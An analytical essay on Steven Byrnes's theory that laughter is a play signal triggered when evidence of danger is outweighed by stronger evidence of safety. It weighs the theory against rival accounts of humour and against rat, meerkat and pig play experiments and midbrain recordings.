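# Steven Byrnes's "A Theory of Laughter" and the innate drive to play

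## What Byrnes proposed: signs of danger outweighed by signs of safety

In his essay *A Theory of Laughter*, Steven Byrnes proposes that a small inborn circuit deep in the brain triggers laughter when it receives some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety. He thinks the circuit evolved because it lets animals, including people, show one another that a fight or a chase is only play.

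Byrnes trained as a physicist and now works on AI safety as a research fellow at Astera, a non-profit research organisation. He posted the essay on 23 August 2023, added a short follow-up on 14 September, and merged the two in December 2024.

### A brain in two parts

Byrnes bases the proposal on a general picture of the brain from *Two subsystems*, the third post in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. He sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. By his account, more than 90% of the human brain does, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem. Their outputs are useless early in life and improve only as experience adjusts an enormous number of connections.

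Byrnes calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It runs rules that come from the genome. One of its jobs is to send the Learning Subsystem signals, above all reward, that determine what the Learning Subsystem learns. Byrnes argues that a squirrel's cortex and a human's cortex run broadly similar learning algorithms. The squirrel becomes good at burying nuts because its brainstem rewards it for doing so. He uses "innate drive" to mean an inborn source of reward or aversion, such as finding food good when hungry.

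Programmers use the term "business logic" for code that meets a specific practical requirement, such as attaching an extra form to tax returns from California. Byrnes borrows the term for inborn rules. For example, if you are malnourished, your sex drive should fall. In *Book review*, which discusses a book about the hypothalamus, he writes a fuller version as mock computer code: when an animal is about to starve, lower its sex drive, raise its pain tolerance, make it feel hungry and increase the reward for eating. In the brain, such a rule would be a cluster of neurons that receives information about the body's energy supply and sends signals to the circuits for mating, pain and appetite.

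Mice behave roughly as the rule would require. Harvard Medical School's *Hunger Cues* describes an experiment in which a researcher, Horio, timed how long mice lingered at the sources of different smells. Well-fed mice that had already encountered a potential mate preferred sex pheromones, but hungry mice did not. The experiment tested only responses to smells, and sex drive involves much more than that.

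Byrnes argues that even an animal with a powerful learning system needs such rules in its genome, because some responses have to work from birth and with others a single mistake is fatal. A mouse, for example, has a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The drawback is that the Steering Subsystem has no access to abstract ideas. Debt, popularity and soy sauce can affect it only through links that the Learning Subsystem has acquired. If someone tells you that there is a spider on your back, your cortex turns the sounds into a meaning, and pathways through the amygdala and elsewhere then set off a reaction in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Any theory that puts laughter in the Steering Subsystem needs a route like this one, because so much of what people laugh at is verbal.

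The scheme resembles the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s that stacked a limbic system and then a neocortex on top of a "lizard brain". Byrnes admits the resemblance but calls the older theory rubbish. The earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers, and he divides the brain by learning rather than evolutionary age. His scheme has some support from anatomy. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of his work, cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits his scheme because a region full of special-purpose rules ought to need many special-purpose cells. However, the count doesn't show which rules the cells carry out, and the article's writer considers the theory far from validated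 in its details.

### Play, and the signal that it is play

Byrnes takes most of his evolutionary story, as he acknowledges, from *The Elephant in the Brain* by Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson. The writer Max Eastman had developed a version of it by 1936. On this view, play is practice. A squirrel that has spent hours wrestling and chasing its siblings will presumably fight and flee better as an adult. Young squirrels can't work that out for themselves, so evolution has made play enjoyable in its own right.

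Practice fights look like real ones, so a nip that lands too hard could turn a game into a fight that injures both animals. Both therefore benefit if they can signal that they are playing and recognise the same signal from the other. Byrnes compares this to the safewords people agree on in combat sports. A play signal is any sound or movement that an animal makes only or mainly during play. Dogs have the play bow, rats make ultrasonic chirps at around 50 kHz, and chimpanzees pant in a way that sounds like laughter. In Byrnes's theory, human laughter is also a play signal and has the same origin.

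The drive to play, which makes a pup look for a chase, is different from the signal of play, which helps the other pup interpret it. Byrnes's circuit controls the signal, and he does not list a reward for playing among its outputs. The difference was easier to see in the 2023 text of *A Theory of Laughter*, where he argued that signs of danger with stronger signs of safety should be enough to make a situation fun, but that people would also need company before they laughed aloud. Someone alone on a roller coaster would probably enjoy the ride but not laugh. Byrnes has since dropped the requirement of company, so his conditions for laughing are now the same as his conditions for having fun. Even so, finding the laughter circuit would not by itself explain what makes play rewarding.

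A squirrel could cheat by signaling play, waiting for the other squirrel to drop its guard, and then attacking in earnest. If that happened often, squirrels should evolve to ignore the signal, and then to stop making it. Byrnes thinks there is a good answer to this problem, though he says he doesn't fully know it. Part of it may be that the signals are hard to fake, or that faking them puts the animal at a disadvantage. He also thinks animals never relax because of the signal alone, since they take in other cues, such as whether they already trust the signaler. For example, a prisoner does not feel safer when a cruel guard points at him and laughs.

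The reply about other cues is the more convincing of the two, but it implies that the more an animal relies on trust it already has, the less a laugh can add. Laughter then probably has only the modest role that Byrnes gives it, which is to keep a game between familiar playmates from turning serious after an accident.

### The rule

Byrnes writes the rule as a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a computer program, and calls it oversimplified:

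1. **Ingredient A.** The hypothalamus and brainstem receive some evidence that the situation is high-stakes, for example dangerous. Byrnes supposes that this evidence consists of some of the same signals that would, by themselves, cause physiological arousal: a faster heartbeat and a general readiness for action, which the sympathetic nervous system brings about.
2. **Ingredient B.** At the same moment they receive stronger evidence that the situation is low-stakes, for example safe. These would be some of the signals that, by themselves, activate the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body down.
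3. **The output.** When both conditions hold, the animal makes its play signals, which for a human means laughing. It also feels a little more energetic, safer and less worried.

Byrnes says the same account applies to rats without changes. He expects other inputs to shift the thresholds, including age, species, temperament and mood (angry people laugh less). He says he doesn't know which signals make up A and B.

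Byrnes's ingredient B is positive evidence of safety, present at the same time as the evidence of danger and stronger than it. The absence of a threat is not enough. In the discussion under *A Theory of Laughter*, a reader described a pedestrian who steps into the road without looking and a car that brakes hard and stops just short. Nobody is hurt, but the story isn't funny, and the reader offered it as a counterexample to any account of laughter based on surprise and arousal. Byrnes replied that the pedestrian would know he was safe but would still feel jumpy for minutes or even hours. Signals of safety might appear gradually as the fright faded, but the two would never overlap strongly enough to set off the circuit. This answer is consistent with the rule, but it depends on a claim about the timing of signals, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

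His reply also depends on Ingredients A and B being signals in the Steering Subsystem, not conscious beliefs. People watching a horror film know the monster can't reach them, but their hearts still pound. So a person can believe "I am safe" while the hypothalamus receives little of Ingredient B, or believe nothing in particular while a sudden noise produces plenty of Ingredient A. Byrnes adds that people may have no conscious access to these signals, and that English may have no exact word for them.

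This is partly why Byrnes replaced the 2023 version's "danger" and "safety" with "high-stakes" and "low-stakes" in many places in the revision. The old words picked out the wrong set of situations. Asking someone on a date or hearing one's baby scream makes the heart race but is not dangerous, while a person who doesn't notice a great danger can stay calm. He could have written "situations that cause arousal", but then the evolutionary half of the theory would not have explained why those situations cause it. "High-stakes" supplies a reason, since courtship, children and social standing all affect how many descendants an animal leaves. The new wording covers more of the laughter that people produce, but it is also looser, so a critic will find it harder to name a funny situation in which nothing was at stake.

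### Why more danger is funnier only up to a point

Byrnes holds that when Ingredient A becomes strong enough, it cuts off Ingredient B, and the experience turns from fun into distress. As A increases, laughter should therefore rise and then fall, in an upside-down U.

Suppose a father is chasing his small daughter around the garden. In this example, with invented numbers, her safety signals, B, are at 8 while her danger signals, A, are at 4 or less, and each point of A above 4 lowers B by 2. She laughs if A is at least 2 and less than B, and within that range she laughs harder as A rises.

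| What the father does | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strolls along behind her | 1 | 8 | No laughter; she gets bored |
| Growls and lunges | 4 | 8 | She laughs |
| Grabs her and swings her round | 5 | 6 | She laughs harder |
| Leaps out of the dark in a mask, roaring | 7 | 2 | She screams and cries |

In the last row, A has grown and has also reduced B, the safety that made this a game. Comparing A with B also explains why a child can react differently to the same act when different people do it. If a stranger growled and lunged, B might start at 3 instead of 8. A would still be 4, which is larger than 3, so the child would run to her father.

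Byrnes gives no numbers, which is a weakness in this part of the theory. Without independent measures of A and B, a defender can explain any joke that falls flat as having too little A, and any joke that offends as having too much. Researchers could test the curve properly by measuring arousal separately, for instance by heart rate, raising it in steps, and checking whether laughter peaks in the middle. Even a clear peak would not distinguish Byrnes's theory from others because, as he points out, psychologists of humour have already proposed many upside-down U's.

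### Why he believes it

Byrnes bases much of his confidence on the match between the rule and the purpose of play. If something sets off an animal's fight-or-flight reactions (Ingredient A), the situation almost certainly resembles a serious one the animal may face later, so it is good practice. But if the danger is real, the animal should get out, and only Ingredient B distinguishes practice from real danger. An engineer building a detector for "useful practice" might well arrive at these two conditions. Byrnes adds that he reached the two halves separately, the rule by introspection and the evolutionary story from a book, and he finds it reassuring that they fit. This is some reassurance, but the same person did the introspecting, the reading and the judging of the fit, and he read the book's account of laughter as a play signal without a rival account of play to compare it with.

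He also argues that the hypothalamus could easily compute such a rule. Signals of roughly the right sort exist there, and he knows of many small clusters of hypothalamic neurons that perform similar innate logic. He believes his knowledge of the brain rules out a great many theories, so he counts this one's survival as strong evidence for it. A sceptic could reply that a region able to compute this rule could compute many others. Byrnes has not been able to name the neurons, and experiments on animals would have to establish whether they exist.

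Byrnes claims that the rule is compatible with all the laughter he knows of, whether in rough play, in conversation or in response to jokes, and he asks readers to send him exceptions. He expects to answer them by saying that he left out some other input, such as anger, or that "high-stakes" was only the nearest English word. He also expects readers to then accuse him of special pleading, a charge he thinks is "totally fair". He still believes that he is getting more out of the rule than he put into it.

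## Does the theory fit when people laugh? Tickling, conversation and jokes

Byrnes applies his rule to laughter in physical play, ordinary conversation and jokes. In each case he has to find one source for Ingredient A and another for Ingredient B. The rule fits physical play best and jokes least well.

### Tickling

Byrnes regards tickling as a form of play-fighting. People startle at an unexpected touch and turn towards it. He supposes that these reactions are strongest where an injury would be most serious, such as the front of the neck, because in a real fight a hand there might be an enemy's. The startle supplies A, and trust in the tickler supplies B. Byrnes's impression is that a terrified person would scream instead of laughing.

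According to Byrnes, people can't tickle themselves because they can't surprise themselves. The brain expects the touch of the person's own hand, just as it expects the sound of their own voice, so the touch doesn't startle them and therefore doesn't produce A. He mentions schizophrenia as an exception. He also suggests that people who enjoy tickling still push the hand away from their most ticklish spots because a touch there raises A so far that it cuts off B, and the fun stops.

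Byrnes says he is no expert on which parts of the body were vulnerable in ancient combat, but he cites an article claiming that ticklish areas tend to be those that defensive reflexes protect. If so, tickling is a good way to test the theory, because a researcher can measure how strongly someone flinches at a touch independently of whether they laugh.

### Conversation

Most laughter has little to do with jokes. The psychologist Robert Provine studied people talking in public places in the United States and recorded what they said just before somebody laughed. His assistants judged only about 10–20% of these remarks to be even remotely humorous. Typical remarks were "I'll see you guys later!" and "Can I join you?" Scott, Cai and Billing (2022) add in *Robert Provine*, a review of his work, that the person laughing is most often the one talking, and that people laugh to show affection, agreement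 and understanding.

Byrnes's theory doesn't start from jokes, so it avoids the difficulty that Provine's finding poses for theories that do. In conversation, Byrnes finds A in confusion, embarrassment, disgust, surprise, broken taboos, and threats to a person's body or status. People can also feel most of these on someone else's behalf. Someone who asks "Can I join you?" risks being refused in front of others, which could supply A, but is probably asking people who will say yes, which could supply B.

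Byrnes thinks that a laugh always conveys that the person laughing has both ingredients, and that the listener must work out why. Suppose a boy at school drops a contact lens and begs a classmate for help, and the classmate laughs and refuses. The boy can infer that his trouble doesn't worry the classmate and that his plea was a little embarrassing to hear, so he takes the laugh as contempt. But if a man half-laughs about how dysfunctional his company is and his wife laughs too, he can infer that she too is annoyed but not seriously worried, so he takes her laugh as sympathy. Once people learn how others interpret laughter, they start to use it for effect, mostly out of habit.

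This is a good account of how one sound can have opposite meanings. It is weaker as evidence for the rule, because Byrnes's list of sources for A is so long that almost any remark could qualify. Provine's examples are all remarks that came before a laugh. To support Byrnes, someone would have to show that those remarks caused more arousal than remarks nobody laughed at.

Contagious laughter is harder for him to explain. According to Scott and colleagues, many laughs happen only because someone else has laughed, and people laugh even at recordings of laughter. They describe a 1991 BBC radio broadcast in which the cricket commentator Jonathan Agnew made a mild sexual pun and began to laugh. Within about thirty seconds his colleague Brian Johnston was laughing too hard to speak. Another person's laugh is a sign of safety, so it could supply B, but the source of A is unclear. Byrnes could point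 to the live microphone and to the producer, who was apparently glaring at both men by the end, but neither would explain why people laugh along with a recording at home.

Byrnes's more general answer is that the Learning Subsystem can learn to predict laughter, so people may laugh just because a situation resembles others in which they have laughed before. Scott and colleagues note that babies don't catch laughter from other people, which fits a learned response. But if learned predictions can set off a laugh by themselves, the rule covers only part of human laughter.

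### Why the rule no longer requires company

The 2023 text of *A Theory of Laughter* required company for laughter, in the sense that the hypothalamus and brainstem must have evidence of a social situation. Byrnes argued that a signal is pointless when nobody can hear it. He also relied on Provine's finding that people laughed about 30 times more often in company than alone. Provine had asked people to keep diaries of when they laughed, smiled and talked, and they did all three much more in company.

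One of Byrnes's test readers, who is autistic, was puzzled by the condition because it didn't match their own experience. Byrnes set the objection aside. Over the next year he worked on a theory of human social instincts and concluded that this inborn evidence of being with others is especially likely to be missing in autistic people. His rule then implied that autistic people should never laugh, which is obviously false, so he dropped the condition.

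Byrnes now explains the 30-fold gap between laughter in company and laughter alone in three ways. People do different things alone and in company, companions themselves can add to A and B, and people deliberately make their laughs louder for social reasons. He suggests that in perhaps 90% of loud laughs by people who aren't autistic, the involuntary part is only a mild chuckle. In 2023 he had considered much the same explanations and thought them too weak to account for so large a gap.

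Some evidence supports the idea that people amplify their laughs. Scott and colleagues report that listeners can tell two speakers apart by their communicative laughter but not by their spontaneous laughter, which suggests that the voluntary speech system helps shape communicative laughter. They think much everyday laughter mixes the two. However, they also cite a study by Addyman and colleagues in which children aged three and four were eight times more likely to laugh at humorous material with other children around than alone. The children had humorous material in both cases, so a difference in activities can't explain the gap. Byrnes would have to say that the other children changed A and B, or that three-year-olds already exaggerate their laughs. Nobody has measured how much either effect contributes. The old rule made a definite prediction, and to his credit, Byrnes gave up the condition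 when that prediction failed.

### Jokes: two thoughts in quick succession

Byrnes suspects that a single conscious thought rarely, if ever, produces A and B together. This doesn't matter for tickling, because A comes directly from the brainstem's reaction to touch and only B depends on a thought. A joke is made of words, so A and B both have to come from thoughts, and Byrnes concludes that a joke needs two thoughts.

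His solution depends on timing. Thoughts can change several times a second, but he estimates that bodily arousal takes perhaps a second or two to fade. If someone has a thought that produces A and then quickly has one that produces B, the two signals overlap in the hypothalamus and the person laughs. Switching back and forth between the thoughts prolongs the laugh. These timings come from introspection, not experiment.

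To avoid picking a convenient example, Byrnes uses a joke that a survey ranked as the funniest in the world. A hunter calls the emergency services because his friend has collapsed and seems to be dead. The operator tells him to first make sure his friend is dead. The operator hears a shot, and then the hunter asks what to do next. Byrnes says the listener understands the instruction through two frames, which are familiar patterns such as "buying and selling". In the medical emergency frame, the instruction means checking whether the friend is dead, while in the hunting frame it means finishing the animal off. Byrnes thinks the emergency supplies A and the hunt supplies B, and that a briefly confused listener flips between the two frames.

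It is hard to see why the hunt would supply safety, since a man shoots his friend, who may have been alive until then, and that should raise the stakes. If the two men were gangsters instead of hunters, the instruction would be just as ambiguous and the joke would probably still work, even though the second meaning would come from a world of murder. The listener's sense of safety more likely comes from knowing that the men are invented, recognising a punchline and understanding what the shot meant. Byrnes accepts some of these sources, saying that an obvious punchline can add to B, that deliberately leaving one out can add to A, and that confusion can supply A and its resolution B. But a listener knows throughout that the story is a joke, just as a child trusts the tickler throughout the game. If that knowledge supplies B, a joke may not need two rapid thoughts.

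### The older theories of humour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes incongruity theory as dominant in philosophy and psychology. According to this theory, people laugh when something violates their expectations. A 1993 experiment by Lambert Deckers strongly supports it. He asked people to lift a series of weights that looked identical. The first several weighed the same, but the next was much heavier or lighter. Most people laughed, although there was no joke and nobody to look down on.

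Incongruity alone isn't enough to make people laugh, because a violated expectation can also frighten or disgust them. James Beattie recognised this in 1779, when he wrote that a stronger emotion such as fear or pity prevents the laugh. Søren Kierkegaard later described the comic as a painless contradiction and the tragic as a suffering one. Both ideas are close to Ingredient B. Byrnes adds that one way of seeing the situation must produce Ingredient A and another must produce Ingredient B. In his example, you are holding a bag of sweets and someone remarks that it is rectangular. You now think of the bag differently, but you don't laugh, because nothing has aroused you. An incongruity theorist could reply that nothing has violated your expectations either. The odd weight doesn't show which theory is right, since it is both unexpected and slightly startling.

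Relief theory, developed by Herbert Spencer and Sigmund Freud, holds that laughter releases nervous energy that the body prepared but no longer needs. It fits a short poem by Harry Graham well. In the poem, a nephew writes to his aunt and then hears that she has died, just too late to save the stamp. Readers begin to feel pity, and the last line makes the pity unnecessary. Hardly any scholars now accept the idea of stored nervous energy. Byrnes agrees that moving from an alarming frame to a calm one can feel like relief, but he thinks people are just as likely to laugh when moving from calm to alarm. Researchers could test this by reversing the order of the two readings in otherwise similar jokes.

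Superiority theory works best for mockery, which Thomas Hobbes explained as "sudden glory" over someone else's defects. Byrnes treats mockery as one of many ways to cause laughter. The listener gets A by imagining another person's trouble and B from knowing that the listener is not in trouble. In the 18th century, Francis Hutcheson objected to Hobbes that a gentleman who sees beggars from his coach feels better off than they are but is more likely to weep than laugh. The example is also a problem for Byrnes, since the gentleman feels vicarious distress and is comfortable himself. Byrnes would need to add that pity suppresses laughter, as he already says of anger.

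### Laughter as a tool for correcting mistakes

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed a quite different function for laughter in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980). He argued that people constantly make mistakes in reasoning, and that each person builds up a large collection of "censors", learned habits that suppress lines of thought that have gone wrong before. In his account, laughter interrupts a faulty thought but keeps attention on it, so that a censor can learn to recognise it. Minsky also thought the most common element in humour was an unexpected change of frame, an idea that anticipated Byrnes's theory by decades.

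Under Minsky's theory, jokes become less funny with repetition because once the censor exists, there is nothing left to learn. He suggested that sexual jokes stay funny because the censors for that subject learn slowly. A reader of *A Theory of Laughter* put the theory to Byrnes, who replied that people learn plenty of censors without laughing. For example, when he practised competition mathematics as a boy, he learned which problems a favourite technique would not solve. This counts against the reader's claim that making a censor produces the feeling of humour, but less against Minsky, who claimed only that humour has a special role in such learning. Byrnes accepts that people who laugh at a joke probably strengthen a censor, but he regards this as a side effect.

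Byrnes's own explanation for why jokes wear out is that arousal uses energy, so the brain learns to stop producing it when it repeatedly proves unnecessary. For the same reason, horror films become less frightening and the rabbits near his house no longer hide from his leashed dog. The reader had pointed out that tickling doesn't wear out as jokes do. Byrnes's theory can accommodate this, because A in tickling comes from an inborn reaction to touch, which learning may affect less. On this point he does at least as well as Minsky, whose censors have no obvious connection with tickling.

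Minsky also guessed that laughter may have begun as a signal to make another person stop doing something dangerous or foolish. In Byrnes's theory, a laugh helps a game continue. Observers could compare the two ideas by recording whether playmates stop or continue what they are doing just after one of them laughs.

By Byrnes's account, *Inside Jokes*, a book by Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams, argues that laughter evolved to help people keep their beliefs accurate. This view has the advantage of covering harmless puns and riddles, where there is an error to notice but little danger. Byrnes, who says he only skimmed the book, answers that play is practice and always involves learning, but much of that learning is physical. Someone fighting off a tickler is practising how to keep a hand away from the neck, which the book's long discussion of tickling doesn't mention. His objection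 is a good one for tickling, but the book still has the better account of puns.

### Two close relatives

Two earlier theories that Byrnes doesn't discuss resemble his more closely than any of these. In 1973 the psychologist Mary Rothbart proposed an arousal-safety model, in which a young child laughs when something raises her arousal and she judges it to be safe. In 2010 Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed the benign violation theory, in which people are amused when something seems wrong or threatening and, at the same time, acceptable. Greenberg (2020), in *Humour as a threat-coding mechanism*, builds on Warren and McGraw's work and argues that what people find funny depends largely on giving new things an "explicably safe" meaning.

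The pairing of threat and safety is therefore not new. Byrnes adds to it by placing the two ingredients in inborn signals instead of judgements, giving an evolutionary reason why a brain would combine them, and predicting that a particular group of neurons does so. McGraw and Warren can measure their ingredients by asking people whether something seems wrong and whether it seems acceptable. Byrnes can't rely on this method, because he thinks people may have no conscious access to A and B.

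### Counterexamples, and what would count against the theory

Byrnes invited readers to find exceptions, and one suggested couples in love, who giggle together although nothing threatens them. Byrnes replied that new love is exciting and that a person's chances of having children can depend heavily on it. The same reader mentioned people who laugh more on cannabis, and Byrnes guessed that the drug might raise B so much that almost any arousal becomes funny.

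That reader also offered a comic from the web series *SMBC* that played with frames but contained no obvious danger. Byrnes looked for arousal in it and found some surprise, tension from some characters belittling others, vicarious embarrassment, and hints of sex and violence. He thought the comic wouldn't be funny without them.

Another reader argued that puns and absurd humour depend on plain surprise. Byrnes agreed that surprise matters, but only because it causes arousal. Nobody laughs at a list of random numbers, even though it is surprising in a sense, and children laugh during a chase that holds no surprise. He adds that listeners may worry about not getting a pun and feel relieved when they do. This explanation is hard to apply to Strickland Gillilan's poem about the antiquity of microbes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes against relief theory. The whole poem,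 "Adam / Had'em", is too short for listeners to start worrying about whether they will get it.

The pedestrian almost hit by a car is a bigger problem for the theory than Byrnes's reply that fright fades slowly suggests. If evidence of danger (A) falls slowly while evidence of safety (B) rises, B should overtake A while some of A remains, and the pedestrian should laugh. Byrnes can avoid this prediction only if A suppresses B until A is almost gone. Some people do laugh shakily after a narrow escape, which would fit the rule better than his reply does.

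Some of these answers deserve the charge of special pleading that Byrnes expected. He already knew that the reader had laughed at the comic, and he could probably have found as much embarrassment and tension in a comic that nobody found funny. A fairer test would have people rate comics for sources of A without knowing which ones had made readers laugh, then check whether the ratings predicted the laughter. His answers about random numbers and worn-out jokes are better, because they rely on facts about arousal that don't depend on the theory.

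Researchers could test the rule by playing short puns to people and measuring their heart rate and sweating between the punchline and the laugh. The timing matters because laughing itself raises the heart rate. If people regularly laughed without trying to, and showed no more arousal beforehand than they did at sentences they found dull, that would be strong evidence against the rule. Byrnes could still say that A was present in the hypothalamus but too weak to affect the heart. To rule that out, researchers would have to find the neurons and record from them.

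## Evidence from animal play and the brain: is there such a circuit?

The most useful experiments for testing Byrnes's theory are on rats. Animal experiments can also test both parts of his evolutionary explanation, that play is practice and that play signals keep it from becoming a real fight.

### Does play make better fighters?

Meerkats should be good subjects for testing whether play is practice. They win the dominant breeding position by serious fighting, so a pup that learned to fight well would benefit greatly. After years of watching wild meerkats in the Kalahari Desert, Sharpe (2005) reported in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* that the ones that had play-fought more did not fight better later. The winners of dominant positions had played no more often as youngsters, and no more successfully, than the littermates they defeated.

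Sharpe also tested a popular rival theory, that play strengthens social bonds. She followed 45 pups from eight litters, as she describes in *Meerkats At Play* (Natural History, 2007). Two pups were as likely to attack each other over food within ten minutes of playing together as at other times. Pups that played a lot did not babysit more later or stay in the group longer, and when they left, they did not go with their favourite playmates.

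Theorists have suggested more than 30 benefits of play, including physical fitness and learning to judge risks. Sharpe's best guess is that play makes the cerebral cortex grow. In Technology Networks' *Scientists Tickle Rats To Reveal Part of the Brain Critical for Laughter*, Michael Brecht, a neuroscientist in Berlin who studies play in rats, similarly calls play a kind of self-training that seems to serve "for growing brains".

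Pigs provide slightly better evidence for practice. In *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression*, researchers counted skin wounds on pigs after a one-to-one contest and again after moving the pigs into new groups. Pigs that had play-fought with many partners had fewer wounds from the contest. But they did not have fewer wounds a day after joining a new group, and the difference after three weeks was too small to rule out chance.

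Sharpe's result does not refute the practice theory. She could only compare meerkats that played more with those that played less, because nobody can stop a wild meerkat from playing. If a little play teaches most of what there is to learn, all her animals may have had enough. Play might also train them to escape from eagles, which fights between meerkats wouldn't reveal. But her result weakens one of Byrnes's main arguments, that his rule is what an engineer would build to detect useful practice. If play mainly helps the cortex to grow, it's less clear why the rule should require signs of danger.

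### Do play signals stop games from turning into fights?

In *The role of 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations as play signals in rats* (2014), Kisko tested what play calls do by cutting the nerves to the larynx in young male rats, which left them unable to make ultrasonic calls. Pairs of silenced cage mates made about half as many playful attacks as normal pairs, but their play did not turn into fights. Young rats made more playful attacks on a silenced stranger than on one that could call.

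Adult rats behaved differently. Kisko gave each of six normal adult males two ten-minute meetings with strangers, one with a silenced rat and one with a rat that could call. She counted playful attacks, which target the nape of the neck, separately from serious ones, which are bites to the face or rump. Serious attacks were significantly more common when one rat was silenced. Burke, Kisko and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding escalation from play to aggression in adult male rats*, also found that play became increasingly rough in every pair of adult strangers, but only pairs with a silenced rat went on to serious biting.

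These results support the idea that calls can keep a game from turning into a fight, but the support comes from adult rats, while Byrnes illustrates his theory with young squirrels and wolf pups. Young rats got by without calls, as did silenced adults that shared a cage, which never seemed to fight seriously. Trust between playmates might explain this. But if animals never lower their guard for a signal alone, as Byrnes holds, calls should be least convincing between strangers, where they seem to matter most.

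The surgery also makes the results harder to interpret because it silenced every ultrasonic call, including the 22 kHz calls that rats make when they submit. A stranger may have kept biting because its opponent could not signal submission. Burke and colleagues found that the calls most likely to calm an encounter were fairly flat ones at 20–30 kHz, well below the pitch of the usual chirp.

It's also doubtful that the chirps occur mainly during play, as Byrnes's play signals must. Burgdorf, Kroes and colleagues (2008) recorded them during mating and aggression too, and Kisko notes that rats also chirp when they expect a drug or meet other rats after a separation. This suggests that the chirps are a general sign of pleasure or eagerness. Byrnes could answer that mating is high-stakes, but it's harder to see what danger a rat perceives while waiting for a drug it likes.

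### Tickled rats and the need to feel safe

In the late 1990s Jaak Panksepp and his student Jeffrey Burgdorf first suggested that these chirps are the rat version of laughter. *A Theory of Laughter* cites their 2000 paper, for which they tickled rats by hand. Later work supports their view that rats enjoy being tickled. *Rat tickling*, a systematic review, lists six experiments on whether tickling makes handling less stressful for rats, and in five of them it did. Tickling also increased dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward.

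Shimpei Ishiyama and Brecht then tested how much a rat's mood affects its response to tickling. In their 2016 study, which Science in the Classroom's *If you give a rat a tickle* reprints with explanations, rats made about 4.5 calls a second when tickled on the belly and about 2.6 when touched there gently. The researchers also tickled rats on a raised platform under bright lights, which makes rats anxious. The rats called much less there, but their calling recovered when they returned to normal conditions. Tickling normally raised the activity of neurons in the part of the cortex that registers touch on the trunk, but on the platform it lowered their activity.

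This is what we would expect from Ingredient B. The touch was the same, the rats felt less safe, and the "laughter" mostly stopped. But the platform probably also added to Ingredient A, since a rat in a bright, high place has more evidence of danger. The result therefore can't separate Byrnes's rule from the simpler rule that frightened rats don't play, which doesn't involve Ingredient A. To test for Ingredient A, researchers would have to keep a rat feeling safe and vary how startling the tickle was. Rats call more when tickled than when touched gently, which is a hint in Byrnes's favour, though they may call more simply because they like tickling more.

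There is some evidence that the reaction to tickling is inborn. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, rats raised with less play than usual responded to tickling as positively as the others. The rats with less play had still played a little, so the experiment doesn't rule out learning, but it suggests that the reaction doesn't require much learning.

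### A midbrain region that rats need for play

The periaqueductal gray (PAG) is a midbrain region that helps control vocal calls, attack, escape and most other instinctive behaviour. A team led by Brecht tested whether rats also need the PAG for play (Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues, 2023, *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*).

They first blocked activity across the PAG by injecting muscimol in four rats and lidocaine in six. With muscimol, the rats called far less when tickled on the back. They also called less when tickled on the belly, which is a stronger stimulus, and were less willing to chase the experimenter's hand. They could still make some calls, so the drug had not simply left them unable to call. Lidocaine had similar effects but also disturbed the rats' movements.

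The team then recorded from 85 PAG neurons in five playful rats. They compared tickling with hand-chasing because the two differ physically. A tickled rat feels strong touch and moves relatively little, while a rat chasing a hand runs about and feels no touch from it. A neuron that responds strongly to both is probably involved in play itself. Sixteen neurons did so, and they were concentrated in the lateral column, a strip that runs lengthwise through the PAG. Almost all sixteen became active before and during the rats' calls.

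These neurons responded less to tickling when the rats were on a bright, raised platform, which makes them anxious. The median rate in the 15 neurons tested there fell from about 11 to 9 impulses a second. Gloveli and colleagues point out that anxiety usually makes rats more aroused, so the neurons' activity can't simply have reflected arousal. The researchers also made neurons in the lateral column sensitive to light and switched them off through optical fibres. The rats then called less when tickled and spent less time playing with other rats, although each test involved only three or four treated animals.

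These neurons are the closest match so far to what Byrnes predicts. Physical play excites them, anxiety dampens them, and they become active just before a call. Byrnes thinks they carry out a decision that other neurons, probably in the hypothalamus, have already made, but the recordings don't show this. The lateral PAG might itself combine the signs of danger and safety, in which case Byrnes would be right about the rule but wrong about its location. That would still fit his broader claim that the rule belongs to the Steering Subsystem, which includes the brainstem and therefore the PAG.

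### Byrnes's search for the controller

Byrnes searched the research for the neurons that make the decision but didn't find them. One candidate was the parvafox nucleus, a small cluster of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus. He thinks the best evidence for it is a 2016 experiment by Roccaro-Waldmeyer and colleagues, in which destroying the nucleus on both sides of the brain reduced rodents' laughter more than tenfold.

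Byrnes nevertheless thinks the parvafox nucleus is more likely to control defence. Cola and colleagues stimulated its neurons directly in 2023, and the results suggested a role in defensive behaviour, as do the areas its fibres run to. The nucleus also doesn't seem to connect to the part of the PAG where Gloveli and colleagues found the play neurons, though Byrnes isn't sure of this.

Byrnes offers two explanations for the loss of laughter. The parvafox nucleus might supply Ingredient A, without which the rule produces no laughter. Or the real controller might be nearby, and the researchers might have destroyed it by accident, since this kind of experiment often damages neighbouring cells and fibres. Researchers could decide between the two by switching off only the parvafox neurons for a few minutes while tickling the animal. The chirps should stop if the parvafox nucleus supplies Ingredient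 A, and continue if the controller is a neighbour. If they stopped, that would especially support Byrnes's theory, because a rival theory in which laughter expresses pure pleasure gives no reason why it should depend on neurons involved in defence.

Byrnes's other candidates include the neighbouring neurons, in the tuberal part of the lateral hypothalamus, and the medial preoptic area, towards the front of the hypothalamus. He cites a 2001 experiment by Wintink and Brudzynski in which stimulating the medial preoptic area could make rats chirp. He also notes that this area contains the main controllers of at least two other friendly social behaviours, including aspects of mating, which makes it a plausible place for a controller of play signals.

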